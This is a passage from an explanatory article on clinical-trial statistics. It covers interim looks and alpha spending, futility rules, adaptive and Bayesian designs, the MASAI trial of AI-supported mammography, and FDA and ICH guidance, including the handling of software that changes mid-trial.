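|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 92 of 200 (46.0%) | 78 of 200 (39.0%) | 1.42 | 4.88 | 0.00005% |
| 2 | 900 | 212 of 450 (47.1%) | 178 of 450 (39.6%) | 2.29 | 3.14 | 0.08% |
| 3 | 1,200 | 289 of 600 (48.2%) | 240 of 600 (40.0%) | 2.85 | 2.69 | 0.38% |

At the second look, t is 900/2,000, or 0.45, and the function allows a total of 0.083%. The first look used almost none of this, so the boundary is the value that Z exceeds 0.083% of the time, which is 3.14. If the committee had met on schedule, with 800 outcomes, the boundary would have been 3.36. The observed Z of 2.29 would have passed an ordinary test with a p-value of 0.02, but it is below the boundary, so the trial continues. Z crosses the boundary at the third look, and the committee recommends stopping the trial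 800 outcomes before its planned end.

The error guarantee holds only if the timing of the looks does not depend on the results. If the committee sees a Z of 2.6 at the third look and decides to meet again in two weeks instead of waiting for 1,600 outcomes, it has chosen a time when the result is more likely to cross the boundary by chance, and the true error rate can exceed 2.5%.

Data would also keep arriving after enrollment stopped, because by the third look the hospitals would have enrolled patients who had not yet reached 90 days. In its draft, the FDA asks companies to report both the interim analysis and a later one with all the data, and to look for an explanation if the estimated effect changes enough to matter.

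### Stopping for futility

A futility rule specifies when the committee should consider stopping a trial because it is unlikely to succeed. The rule can only turn a possible success into a failure, so it cannot by itself increase the type I error rate. Problems arise when a company tries to use the resulting reduction in type I error to justify a less strict threshold for success.

Suppose a trial has one interim analysis, at the halfway point, and stops there only for futility, if Z is below 1. The final test requires Z above 1.96. If the treatment is useless, Z is below 1 at the halfway point about 84% of the time. Most of the trials stopped this way would have failed anyway, but a few would have passed the final test, so stopping them lowers the type I error rate from 2.5% to about 2.0%. The company could then reduce the final threshold to 1.85, which brings the rate back up to 2.5% and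 gives a good treatment a slightly better chance of passing.

The futility rule is then binding, because the calculation assumes the company will obey it. If the company sees a Z of 0.8 halfway, continues the trial anyway and still uses the threshold of 1.85, the guarantee no longer holds. A company that always ignored the rule would have a type I error rate of about 3.2%.

With a non-binding rule, the threshold stays at 1.96 and the error rate is at most 2.5% whether or not the company stops the trial. The FDA draft generally recommends this kind of rule because the decision to stop rarely depends on one number. A treatment that is slightly behind on the main outcome may have far fewer side effects than expected, and the committee should be free to take that into account. A non-binding rule slightly reduces the trial's power.

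### Why early stopping exaggerates the effect

In the stroke trial, the standard error at the third look was about 2.9 percentage points, so the boundary of 2.69 required an observed difference of at least 7.7 points. If the true benefit is 5 points, every trial that stops at this look will overestimate it by at least 50%. Slightly under a fifth of trials with that true benefit would stop by the third look. Stopping at the second look would require an observed difference of more than 10 points.

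The boundaries control how often an ineffective treatment passes, but they don't prevent this exaggeration. Trials that continue to the end tend to slightly underestimate the effect, because the trials with the luckiest results have already stopped. The average bias across all possible trials is modest. But doctors and regulators see only one trial, and if it stopped early, its reported effect is probably too large.

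This bias matters even when the treatment works. A regulator might accept a drug with a serious side effect if it helps 8 patients in 100 but refuse it if it helps 5. Statistical methods can reduce or remove the bias by accounting for the other points at which the trial could have stopped. In its draft, the FDA asks companies to plan for these methods along with the boundaries.

### The MASAI trial: an interim look for safety

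MASAI, a large trial of AI-supported mammography, included a planned interim analysis. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram, and the trial tested whether software could be used to select those that need only one reader. The program, Transpara, scored each examination's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The readers could see the score, and for scores of 8 and above the program also marked suspicious areas.

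A single reader may miss cancers that a second would have caught. Some of these later become interval cancers, meaning cancers diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. The interval cancer rate was the primary outcome, and the noninferiority margin allowed at most 20% more interval cancers with AI than without. The researchers calculated they needed 100,000 women and at least two years of follow-up.

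The researchers planned a safety analysis after 80,000 women so that they would not have to wait two years to learn whether the software was making screening worse. They expected standard reading to find about 5 cancers per 1,000 women, and they could halt the trial if the rate with AI was as low as 3. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) reports the analysis.

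| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 39,996 | 40,024 |
| Cancers found at screening | 244 (6.1 per 1,000) | 203 (5.1 per 1,000) |
| Women called back for more tests | 861 | 817 |
| False positives | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Screen readings | 46,345 | 83,231 |

The result was far above the safety limit, and the trial continued. At a true rate of 3 per 1,000, the AI group would have had about 120 cancers, give or take 11, but it had 244.

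That limit was easy to meet. If AI had reduced detection from 5 to 4 per 1,000, the AI group would have had about 160 detected cancers, and the trial would almost certainly have passed its safety check even though AI was missing a fifth of the cancers that standard reading finds. The interim analysis could rule out a disastrous drop in detection, but it was not designed to detect a drop of one fifth.

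It could not answer the main question either. The researchers extracted the data in September 2022, 17 months after the first women joined, so nobody had completed two years of follow-up. Finding more cancers was encouraging, but the p-value for the difference was 0.052. The AI group also had 60 in situ cancers, which had not spread beyond where they started, against 38 in the other group. Some of these would never have caused harm. The extra detections could therefore mean fewer dangerous cancers later, more unnecessary treatment, or both.

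The interim analysis used a different outcome and could stop the trial only for poor performance. It therefore gave the software no extra chance to succeed on interval cancers, and the final test needed no stricter threshold. However, the MASAI team was less separated from its data than the FDA recommends for drug trials. The trial's own statistician did the analysis, and recruitment continued for another 11 weeks after the team had seen the preliminary detection results. The radiologists also knew which images belonged to the AI group. This could have affected how carefully they read the images, but it is harder to see how it would affect whether a woman later developed symptoms and was diagnosed elsewhere.

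### What the final MASAI results added

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper limit of the interval was below the noninferiority margin of 1.20, so AI-supported reading passed the noninferiority test.

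The trial passed its main test narrowly. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives group sizes of 53,043 and 52,872, which together with the rates imply 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. By the usual approximation, two more in the AI group would have moved the upper limit above 1.20, and the trial would have failed that test even though the AI group still had the lower rate. Interval cancers are rare, so even a very large screening trial has few of them to count.

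The data are compatible with anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase in interval cancers, so they do not establish that AI prevents them. Gommers told Diagnostic Imaging (2026) that the study "was not powered to show superiority".

The evidence on detection became much stronger after the interim look. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that in the full trial population, AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0, with a p-value of 0.0021. This was the second analysis of the same outcome, but the extra look makes little difference because the p-value is well below even the threshold of about 0.029 that Pocock's boundary sets for two equally spaced looks. Sánchez also notes that none of the trial's analyses measured deaths from breast cancer or unnecessary diagnoses.

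### When the regulator watches as the data arrive

MASAI had one scheduled interim safety analysis. In April 2026 the FDA announced a plan for "real-time clinical trials", in which the agency and the company agree on criteria for reporting signals. The FDA then receives those signals while the trial is running, instead of waiting for the company to analyse and submit its data. The first two examples are AstraZeneca's Phase 2 TRAVERSE trial in mantle cell lymphoma and Amgen's Phase 1b trial in small cell lung cancer. By the time of the announcement, the FDA had received and checked signals from AstraZeneca's trial.

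The FDA will monitor high-level signals of safety and effectiveness but will not collect all the data on individual patients, according to Bloomberg Law's *FDA Plans to Speed Up Drug Trials With Real-Time Data, AI* (2026). FDA Law Blog's *FDA Announces New Real-Time Clinical Trial Initiative to Expedite Development* reports that the signals will at first cover only endpoints that the agency and the company have agreed on in advance.

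The agency also proposed a wider pilot and planned to finish choosing participants in August 2026. FDA's request for comments, *AI-Enabled Optimization of Early-Phase Clinical Trials Pilot Program* (2026), limits the pilot to early trials of drugs and biological products, which excludes trials of AI devices. AI would help run the trials, for example by finding suitable patients or spotting safety problems. The agency asks how to measure speed, safety and the quality of decisions, and whether the pilot's milestones should include interim analyses. The request does not mention type I error or alpha spending.

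That omission is less alarming in early trials than it would be in pivotal ones. A false success in a Phase 1 trial usually leads to another trial, which will probably expose the mistake. But the FDA sometimes approves cancer drugs on the basis of Phase 2 results, and its stated goal is to run real-time, continuous trials "across all phases of drug development". A pivotal trial would have to address error control.

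Looking at trial data early increases the type I error rate only if a good result can lead to a claim of success before the planned analysis. If the agency received an update every week for a year and a company could claim success whenever the two-sided p-value fell below 0.05, a useless drug would have roughly a 32% chance of producing a false finding, and in half of those cases it would look beneficial. Agreeing on the endpoint in advance would not prevent this, because the error comes from having many chances to stop.

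An alpha-spending function would help only if the timing of the formal looks stayed independent of the results. This is harder to guarantee when the people discussing the timing have already seen the latest figures. The company and the agency could fix the decision dates before the first patient enrols and use the live data only for safety. They could also use methods designed for continuous looking, which the section on Bayesian and anytime-valid tests covers.

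It is also difficult to keep the company blind to the results. If FDA reviewers see that a drug is doing well and then call the company to discuss its next trial, the company can infer something about the results from the call. The agency says real-time data could reduce or eliminate the pause between phases, but a company could draw the same inference from being able to plan the next phase sooner than expected. The draft on adaptive trials addresses this problem by restricting who sees the results and having the committee pass on its recommendations without the figures behind them. A real-time pivotal trial would need a similar barrier between the FDA reviewers who watch the data and those who talk to the company.

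Janet Woodcock, a former acting head of the FDA, doubts the approach will spread far. In Clinical Research News' *FDA's Real-Time Clinical Trials Initiative Takes Shape* (2026), she predicts it will be "an extremely modest tool only for use in special circumstances", because there are thousands of trials and only hundreds of reviewers. She also questions its value in blinded trials, where reviewers would not have the context to interpret a single patient's side effect. Companies and academics who commented on the pilot wanted clearer objectives and specific measures of success, according to RAPS's *FDA asked to clarify AI pilot objectives for early-phase clinical trials*. As of November 2026, Schell still considered it unproven that real-time reporting would make drug development much faster (*Washington's Clinical Trial Alphabet Soup*).

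## Adaptive designs: changing a trial while it runs

An alpha-spending plan lets a trial end early but leaves everything else about it fixed. Before the trial starts, companies have to guess how many patients they need, which dose to test and who will benefit, and a wrong guess can make a trial of a good product fail. An adaptive design lets them correct some of these guesses during the trial, through changes that were planned in advance and depend on the data so far. The FDA's E20 draft includes early stopping among these changes but does not cover unplanned ones, such as those a committee proposes after a surprising result.

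Every adaptation violates the same assumption of ordinary statistical tests, that early results do not affect how the company collects the rest of the data.

### Changing the number of patients

Suppose a company wants an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point fall in blood pressure. If it assumes that patients' readings have a standard deviation of 10 points, it will plan for 63 patients per group. If the standard deviation is really 12, it needs 91, so the planned trial will be too small.

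The company can check the standard deviation partway through by pooling all the patients without knowing who got the drug. Statisticians call this blinded sample size re-estimation. If the drug works, the pooled figure is slightly too high (about 12.3 instead of 12) because it includes part of the difference between the groups. But someone who sees the figure can learn very little from it about whether the drug works, so the ordinary test is often still acceptable at the end.

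Noninferiority trials need more care because the two groups differ when a product is exactly at the noninferiority margin, so the pooled spread carries some information about the difference. According to the FDA draft, the ordinary test can then exceed its intended error rate. Many AI products are tested for noninferiority, as the mammography software was in MASAI.

In unblinded re-estimation, someone looks at the estimated effect and changes the sample size accordingly. This is much riskier. In 1995 Michael Proschan and Sally Hunsberger calculated the worst case, in which a company picks whatever second-stage size gives a useless product the best chance of passing, then pools all the patients and applies the ordinary test. The type I error rate becomes

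α + e^(−z²/2) / 4

where z is the usual threshold. For a one-sided test at 2.5%, z is 1.96 and the true error rate is 6.2%. At 5%, it is 11.5%.

The formula comes from the company's best strategy at each value of Z₁, the first-stage result:

- If Z₁ is above 1.96, the company stops and claims success.
- If Z₁ is between 0 and 1.96, the best total sample is (1.96/Z₁)² times the first stage. With 100 patients and a Z₁ of 1, that means 384 in total. The product then passes if Z₁² + Z₂² is above 1.96², where Z₂ is the result from the new patients alone.
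- If Z₁ is negative, the company enrols so many new patients that the first stage hardly matters, and the product passes about 2.5% of the time.

On a graph of Z₁ against Z₂, the passing results with both values positive lie outside a circle of radius 1.96 and have a probability of 3.7%. Passing results where only Z₁ is positive add 1.25%, and those where only Z₂ is positive add another 1.25%, for a total of 6.2%.

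No company could enrol patients without limit, so 6.2% is a ceiling. Chen, DeMets and Lan showed in 2004 that adding patients does not inflate the false-positive rate if the interim result is promising enough. In a trial with one interim look halfway through, Z₁ must be above about 1.39, the value at which the current trend would bring the final Z to 1.96.

### Combining the stages with fixed weights

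A more general solution is to analyse the two stages separately and combine them using weights chosen before the trial. The inverse normal combination test uses

Z = w₁Z₁ + w₂Z₂, with w₁² + w₂² = 1

and declares success if Z is above 1.96.

To see why this works, suppose the product has no effect. Z₂ is calculated only from new patients and scaled by its own standard error, so it follows a standard normal distribution whatever the first-stage result and the second-stage size it led to. Z₂ is therefore independent of Z₁. A weighted sum of two independent standard normal variables is normal with variance w₁² + w₂², which is 1 here, so Z exceeds 1.96 exactly 2.5% of the time. The proof doesn't depend on the rule for choosing the second-stage size, so any rule is allowed, and the committee can even depart from it.

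In another version of the hypothetical stroke alert trial, there is one interim look after 1,000 patients, and each stage has a weight of 0.707. Z₁ is 1.2, and the committee increases the second stage from 1,000 patients to 2,000. The new patients give a Z₂ of 1.9. The combined result is 0.707 × 1.2 + 0.707 × 1.9 = 2.19, and the software passes.

The drawback is that patients no longer count equally. Suppose Z₁ had been only 0.6, the committee had enrolled 4,000 new patients, and Z₂ had been 2.0. Pooling all 5,000 patients gives 2.06, which passes, but the combination test gives 1.84, which fails. Each new patient counts half as much as each earlier one because the weights still reflect the original plan. Some statisticians object to this on principle, but it seems hard to avoid, since the company enrolled the extra patients only because it had seen the early result.

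The proof also requires the two stages to be separate. In the stroke trial, some patients will have enrolled less than 90 days before the interim look. If the committee sees how they are doing after a week, and their 90-day outcomes then count towards Z₂, it has chosen the sample size with partial knowledge of Z₂. The FDA draft notes that this can inflate the error even with a combination test. One remedy is to assign patients to a stage by when they enrolled, regardless of when their outcomes arrive.

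### The conditional error principle

Hans-Helge Müller and Helmut Schäfer described a broader version of the idea in 2001. At the interim look, the statisticians calculate the conditional error, which is the chance, given the data so far, that the original design would declare success if the product had no effect. The company may then redesign the rest of the trial in any way that keeps the chance of a false success at or below the conditional error.

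For the combination test, the conditional error is

A(Z₁) = 1 − Φ((1.96 − w₁Z₁) / w₂)

With equal weights and a Z₁ of 1.2, the conditional error is 5.8%, so the remaining patients must give a Z₂ above 1.57. The company could use that 5.8% in one larger stage or divide it among several further looks. The conditional error averages 2.5% over all possible first-stage results, so the trial keeps its overall error rate.

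Mathematically, this holds even for unplanned changes. Regulators are stricter, partly because a company that redesigns its trial after seeing the results may have changed more than the sample size.

### Dropping treatments and narrowing the population

A trial can start with two doses and a placebo and drop the worse-performing dose at the interim analysis. If neither dose works and the company drops one halfway, pools the remaining dose's results from both stages and applies the ordinary test, the type I error rate is about 4.0% instead of 2.5%. The rate rises because the remaining dose was selected partly due to chance, and the pooled analysis includes the early results that led to its selection.

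A combination test alone does not solve this, because Z₁ now comes from the better of two doses. One valid method also tests the claim that neither dose works, and doubles the first-stage p-value in that test to allow for the choice. Suppose the better dose has a Z of 1.6 in the first stage and 1.4 among the new patients. Combining these without adjustment gives 2.12, which passes. Doubling the first-stage p-value from 0.055 to 0.11 lowers the first-stage Z to 1.23 and the combined Z to 1.86, so the dose fails.

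The estimated effect of the chosen dose will also tend to be too high, even if the company chooses it using a different outcome that predicts the main one. This probably happened with the best of rentosertib's three dosing schedules. If the company looks at the data too early, it may also keep the wrong dose. The FDA draft therefore treats dose selection within a pivotal trial as a way to settle a remaining doubt between two good candidates after a proper dose-finding study.

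Narrowing the population works similarly. A trial of stroke alerts might enrol patients everywhere, then continue only in hospitals with no specialist on site at night. If the alerts do nothing and the patients are split into two equal halves, the better-looking half will still show an apparent benefit of 0.56 standard errors on average. Choosing that half and pooling its data from before and after the choice therefore raises the chance of a false positive. Under the FDA draft, companies should name the candidate groups in advance and support them with a biological reason or earlier results. If the trial continues in everyone, the company must also show enough benefit outside the favoured group, because a large effect in half the patients can make the overall average look good.

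### Changing who gets which treatment

Response-adaptive randomisation gives new patients a higher chance of getting whichever treatment is doing better. This is ethically attractive because fewer people in the trial should end up with the worse treatment. However, if something else that affects outcomes also changes during the trial, it can bias the comparison between treatments.

Suppose a treatment does nothing but, by chance, has a small lead after 1,000 patients. The trial then assigns 75% of new patients to it. Meanwhile, ordinary care improves and recovery rates rise in both groups.

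| | New treatment recovered | Control recovered |
|---|---|---|
| First 1,000 patients | 205 of 500 (41%) | 195 of 500 (39%) |
| Next 1,000 patients | 450 of 750 (60%) | 150 of 250 (60%) |
| All 2,000 patients | 655 of 1,250 (52.4%) | 345 of 750 (46.0%) |

The pooled comparison gives a Z of 2.8, well above 1.96, because most of the treated patients arrived after care had improved. Comparing patients only within each half and weighting the halves equally gives a Z of about 0.5. The FDA draft suggests this approach and changing the allocation only once or a few times. The uneven split also wastes patients, since groups of 750 and 250 provide about as much information as two groups of 375.

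Platform trials compare several treatments with one shared control group, and treatments can join or leave while the trial runs. They have the same problem with time if a treatment that joins in the third year is compared with control patients from the first. Comparing each treatment only with control patients enrolled over the same period avoids this problem. Sharing a control group also links the results, as sharing a test set does. With five useless treatments and equal groups, the chance of at least one false success is about 9%, compared with 12% for five separate trials, but false successes tend to occur together.

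The FDA covers platform trials in a separate draft guidance on master protocols, which it first issued in 2023 and has since revised (RAPS, *FDA revises master protocol guidance with new section on basket trials*). Industry and patient groups have asked for further changes, and two industry groups want closer agreement with regulators in other countries (RAPS, *Industry, patient groups seek changes to FDA’s revised master protocols guidance*).

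### What regulators require

The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) has taken much longer to develop E20 than planned. The working group planned to finish it in 2023, according to a timetable in slides by Dragalin (2020), but ICH did not endorse the draft until June 2025.

E20 still appears to be a draft in December 2026. ICH has finalised other guidelines at its meetings this year, including those on good clinical practice (Swissmedic, *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals*) and stability testing (RAPS, *Final ICH Q1 stability testing guideline expected to be released soon*). Neither report mentions the adoption of E20.

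| Principle | What the E20 draft asks of the company |
|---|---|
| Prespecification | Set out the timing of looks, the possible changes, the expected rule and the analysis before the trial starts |
| Error control | Use a test that keeps the type I error rate at its limit despite the changes |
| Reliable estimates | Measure the bias in the estimated effect and use methods that reduce it |
| Trial integrity | Keep interim results by treatment group away from the company, doctors and patients |

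The draft generally favours tests, such as combination tests, that stay valid if the committee departs from the expected rule. As with non-binding futility rules, the committee may have good reason to do so, because an unexpected side effect may make the lower of two doses the better choice even if the rule selects the higher dose for its effectiveness.

Integrity is harder to protect in an adaptive trial because a change to the trial can reveal the interim result. If a formula sets the new sample size from the interim effect, anyone who knows the formula and the new size can work out the effect. The FDA draft suggests allowing only a few possible sizes, so that each one fits a wide range of results, and keeping the exact rule in a confidential document.

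The FDA's 2019 guidance on adaptive trials of drugs and biological products is based on much the same four principles. Its 2016 guidance for medical devices is more relevant to most AI products. It emphasises controlling the chance of wrong conclusions and limiting operational bias, which arises when people change their behaviour because they have learned something about the results.

### The dispute over justification

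Companies say regulators demand more justification for an adaptive design than for a fixed one. *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the European Medicines Agency (EMA) received 22 comments on E20. In EMA's *Overview of comments received* (2026), the European drug industry federation EFPIA writes that "sponsors should not be constantly challenged to justify adaptive designs". It argues that sponsors should often have to justify fixed designs too, because a trial with no interim look may continue long after the data could have shown that the treatment was failing.

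EFPIA also complains that the draft treats every adaptive design as poorly understood, including group sequential designs, which statisticians have used for decades. A group of industry statisticians made a similar point about the simulations that companies might have to document for a simple futility rule. Eglovitch reports that the Association of Clinical Research Organizations, whose members run trials for drug companies, told EMA that comparing many candidate designs especially burdens small firms.

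Regulators argue that a pivotal trial is supposed to confirm an answer, and a company that still needs to change several things may not be ready to run one. Separate trials give it time to study one set of results before planning the next. Complicated designs are also harder to check. When no formula gives the type I error rate, the company has to simulate the trial many times assuming the treatment does nothing, and it cannot simulate every set of circumstances in which that might be true. The FDA draft suggests 100,000 or more simulated trials for each scenario. That would estimate a 2.5% error rate to within about 0.1 percentage points, compared with about one point for 1,000 simulated trials.

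Regulators and EFPIA are closer on simple designs than the complaint suggests. In the draft, regulators accept that a carefully planned interim look with proper stopping rules may add very little uncertainty. But they still expect a "clear and compelling justification" for any adaptive design, and EFPIA has a good case that a standard group sequential trial should not need one. The regulators' position is much stronger for a trial that might change its dose, population and size at once.

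However, EFPIA also wants the guideline to put more weight on following the planned rules, since a test that remains valid under any departure from them may be so conservative that the adaptive design loses its advantage.

### When the software changes during the trial

A software company can replace the product being tested between one patient and the next, whereas a drug trial can change the dose but not the molecule. The company may want to fix a fault, support a new scanner, or switch to a better model it has developed during the trial.

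In a device trial that needs the FDA's approval to run, US rules let the sponsor make small developmental changes to the device if it notifies the agency within five days and the changes do not significantly alter the device's design or basic principles of operation. These rules determine whether the trial may continue, but not whether the sponsor may pool the results from before and after the change.

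A combination test can still control the error, but it may test the wrong claim. Suppose the first version of the stroke alert gives a Z of 3.0, the company replaces it halfway through the trial, and the second version gives 0.2. With equal weights, the combined Z is 2.26, which passes. This is good evidence that at least one version helps patients, but there is almost no evidence that the second version works, and that is the one the company will sell. The first half of the trial supports a claim about the second version only to the extent that the two versions behave alike.

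Comparing the results of the two halves is a weak way to check this. If a trial is designed to have an 80% chance of detecting the expected effect, but the first version works as expected and the second does nothing, an ordinary two-sided test will detect the difference between the versions only about 29% of the time. This assumes each version serves half the patients.

Software allows a better check, because the company can run both versions on the same stored scans. If the update only changed the colour of a button and every output is identical, pooling the results from both versions is reasonable, unless the button affects whether doctors notice the alert. If the versions disagree on 5% of scans, the company can look at which patients are affected and how much a wrong alert would matter for them. For a claim about accuracy alone, it could even score the new version on all the scans from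 the first half of the trial, provided nobody used those patients' data to develop it.

If a company substantially changes its software halfway through a trial, the safest analysis tests the new version only on patients randomly assigned after the change, which leaves out half the sample. Rerunning the new version on earlier patients' stored scans shows which alerts it would have sent, but not what doctors would have done with them, so it cannot replace the missing half of a trial that measures what happens to patients. Locking the software before the trial, as the makers of IDx-DR did, avoids the problem, but the company may finish the trial with evidence for a version it no longer wants to sell.

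Software that keeps learning during the trial is an extreme case, since each version might be used for only a few patients. Such a trial could show that patients did better with the changing software than without it, but it would provide little evidence about the version in use on the last day.

### Using a prediction to make each patient count for more

Machine learning can also help with the original problem of a trial that is too small, without changing the trial. In prognostic covariate adjustment, statisticians train a model on past patients who received standard care. The model then uses only pre-treatment information to predict how each trial participant would do on standard care. The final analysis includes this prediction as a covariate, a patient characteristic it adjusts for.

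The prediction helps because it explains some of the variation between patients. If a patient with severe disease does badly, as the model predicted, that result adds less noise to the comparison. In a large trial with equal groups, a correlation of r between predicted and actual outcomes reduces the variance of the estimated effect by a factor of about 1 − r². With a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls by 25%, and 750 patients provide as much information as 1,000 would without the prediction.

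A bad model need not cause false approvals. Random assignment does not depend on the predictions, so they are the same on average in both groups, and subtracting them from the outcomes favours neither group. If the model is useless, its predictions barely correlate with the outcomes and the company gains almost nothing from using it. If its predictions are 10 points too high for everybody, the error cancels when the analysis compares the groups.

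This protection depends on fixing the model and the analysis before anyone sees outcomes by treatment group. A company that tried ten models on the finished trial and reported the one with the smallest p-value would be running ten tests. A 2022 EMA opinion supports the method for Phase 2 and 3 trials with continuous outcomes, and the FDA's 2023 guidance on covariates allows adjustment for characteristics measured before treatment.

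When predictions replace control patients, the prediction errors no longer cancel. If the model predicts that 40% of patients would recover on standard care and the true figure is 45%, a useless treatment will appear to help 5 patients in every 100. Enrolling more patients would only make that false result look more certain.

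## Bayesian trials and tests that stay valid at every look

Alpha spending is hard to rely on when new results arrive constantly, as they would in the FDA's real-time trials. Bayesian trials and anytime-valid tests both let people check the results whenever they like. A Bayesian trial gives the probability that the product works, but the accuracy of that probability depends on the assumptions the company made beforehand. An anytime-valid test keeps the type I error rate within its limit however often anyone looks, usually with some loss of power.

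### How a Bayesian trial reaches a decision

A Bayesian analysis begins with a prior distribution, which gives a probability to each possible size of the effect before the trial. Bayes' theorem multiplies each of these probabilities by the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed data if the effect were that size. Rescaling the results so that they add up to 1 gives the posterior distribution.

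The stroke detector flagged 172 of 200 patients. With a prior in which every sensitivity from 0 to 100% is equally likely, the posterior probability that its true sensitivity is above 80% is 98.3%. With a more sceptical prior, equivalent to 40 earlier patients of whom the software flagged 32, the probability is 97.9%.

According to FDA's draft guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), the success rule in such trials usually has the form Pr(d > a) > c, where d is the true effect, a is the smallest effect that counts as a benefit, and c is the required probability. For the detector, a is 80%, and c might be 97.5%.

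Some trials instead stop based on the predictive probability, the chance that the trial will succeed if it continues. Sokolova and Sokolov (2026), in *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials*, describe a trial of the ThermoCool catheter, which treats an irregular heartbeat. The trial stopped at its first interim analysis, when this probability reached 99.9%.

### Why the posterior ignores the stopping rule

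Suppose one company planned to test 200 patients, and another planned to continue until its software had missed 28. Both finish with 172 flagged and 28 missed. For a true sensitivity θ, the likelihood in both trials is a constant times θ¹⁷²(1 − θ)²⁸. The constants differ because the last patient in the second trial must be a miss, but neither depends on θ, so they cancel when the posterior is rescaled to total 1. With the same prior, both companies get the same posterior.

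The first company's p-value is 1.8% and the second's is 1.2%. They differ because a p-value also counts results that could have happened but did not, and the two plans allow different ones.

The same reasoning applies to a company that stops a trial because its results look good. The decision depends only on data already in the posterior, so stopping adds no information about θ.

The type I error rate still rises with each added look. Unlike the posterior probability, it is calculated with the true sensitivity fixed at exactly 80%, and it measures how often the posterior would pass 97.5% at any look. Sokolova and Sokolov simulated a trial of a useless treatment with 200 patients per group and 20 looks. The posterior probability of benefit passed 97.5% at some look in 13.5% of the trials, nearly as often as an uncorrected p-value gave a false success (14.8%). To keep the rate below 2.5%, they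 had to raise the threshold to about 99.8%.

The Bayesian trial instead offers a guarantee about its conclusions. If many detectors had true sensitivities distributed exactly according to the prior, then among those whose trials stopped with at least a 97.5% posterior probability that sensitivity exceeds 80%, no more than 2.5% would really be at or below 80%, however often the companies looked at the data. Harrell, a Vanderbilt biostatistician who advises the FDA, explains in *Goal-Driven Flexible Bayesian Design* that the type I error rate is the chance of a positive result when there is no effect, while the Bayesian figure is the chance that there is no effect when the result is positive. He argues that decision-makers want to know the second.

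It probably is, but the guarantee depends on the prior. If most detectors that companies submit are worse than the prior implies, more than 2.5% of the successes will be false, and this will be hard to detect from the trial itself.

### Should regulators demand type I error control?

There is least disagreement when the prior contains little outside information. Berry Consultants (2025), a firm that designs Bayesian trials, says the vast majority of Bayesian adaptive trials use such priors. The company seeking approval can then calibrate the trial by choosing c, through calculation or simulation, so that the type I error rate stays at 2.5%. This preserves the regulator's usual protection against false positives while still giving the company the practical advantages of posterior and predictive probabilities.

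A sceptical prior can do part of this work. If the prior is centred on no effect and worth n₀ patients, then after n patients the posterior probability of benefit reaches 97.5% only when

Z ≥ 1.96 × √(1 + n₀/n)

If the prior carries as much weight as data from 50 patients, the required Z-score is 2.77 after 50 patients but only 2.19 after 200. The boundary starts high and falls as data accumulate, much like the O'Brien-Fleming boundary.

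The serious dispute is about borrowing, where the prior includes results from earlier studies. Suppose the detector flagged 90 of 100 patients in an earlier study, and the company counts those patients in full. The new trial then needs to flag only 164 of 200 patients, or 82%, to pass the 97.5% rule. If the true sensitivity among the new patients is 80%, the trial will pass about 27% of the time.

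To a regulator, 27% suggests the test is broken. The company chose which earlier study to include, and those 100 patients may have come from a hospital where blockages were unusually easy to see. FDA's E20 draft warns that a wrong prior can lead to losing control of false positives. A type I error limit protects against this because it doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs about the earlier data.

Berry Consultants answers that the 27% applies to an unlikely situation. If the earlier patients resemble the new ones, a detector with 80% sensitivity would have flagged 90 or more of them only about 0.6% of the time. Forcing the rate back to 2.5% would also remove the benefit of using the earlier study, since the company would again need 172 flagged out of 200. In *Can Borrowing Historical Data Ever Increase Power?*, Viele acknowledges papers showing that borrowing past control patients cannot raise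 power under standard type I error control, but argues that the answer depends on what is being controlled.

The firm also complains that E20 pays too little attention to the harm of rejecting treatments that work. It agrees that companies should calculate the chance of a false success and show it to the regulator, but it opposes a fixed limit of 2.5% regardless of the disease and the earlier evidence. It recommends dynamic borrowing, in which the earlier data count for less if the new results disagree with them.

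The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether the earlier patients resemble the new ones, and no choice of error rate can settle that. The case for borrowing earlier data is strongest when new patients are scarce and the earlier study was a randomised trial of the same product. It is much weaker for a common condition, where the company could test more people.

### What the guidance allows

The FDA draft of January 2026, which covers drugs and biological products, accepts three ways to set the success rule:

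- The company calibrates it to the type I error rate. The draft considers this suitable for complex adaptive designs and for priors with little information.
- The company and the agency interpret the posterior probability directly. The prior must then accurately summarise what was known before the trial.
- They weigh benefits against risks, possibly with a formula for the harm of each kind of mistake.

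If the agency agrees to a trial without calibration, the company must still show how the design performs. It can simulate trials under one prior and analyse them under another, then count how many of the declared successes involved a product that was effective in the simulation. The draft notes that the choice of prior matters most when the trial is small or has an early interim analysis, which is also when a company might most want to stop the trial.

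Borrowing already has precedents. In 2022, the FDA approved Rebyota, a treatment to prevent repeated *C. difficile* gut infections, after a main Phase 3 analysis that formally included data from a Phase 2 trial. Comments on the draft were due by 13 March 2026, according to BioPharm International (2026).

E20 is more cautious. Its principles, including control of false positives, apply to both Bayesian and conventional designs, and companies that borrow data should explain why they could not run a full trial without borrowing. A footnote describes the Bayesian section as "not fully harmonized", meaning the regulators behind the draft have not yet fully agreed on it.

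Most AI medical products are devices, and the FDA's device centre has had its own Bayesian guidance since 2010. Under this guidance, the agency asks companies to report the type I error rate but may accept a higher rate than usual, case by case, when the earlier information is good. Part of the agency's reasoning is that many devices work physically and locally, so results for one generation can predict those of a slightly modified successor. This reasoning suits a catheter better than a retrained model, which may miss different patients than the previous version did, even if its overall accuracy barely changes.

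### Betting against the null hypothesis

Anytime-valid tests do not need a prior to control error. They use e-values. An e-value is a number calculated from the data that is never negative and whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. A company can calculate one for each new patient and multiply them together to get a running total, E. The French mathematician Jean Ville proved the key result in 1939. If the null hypothesis is true,

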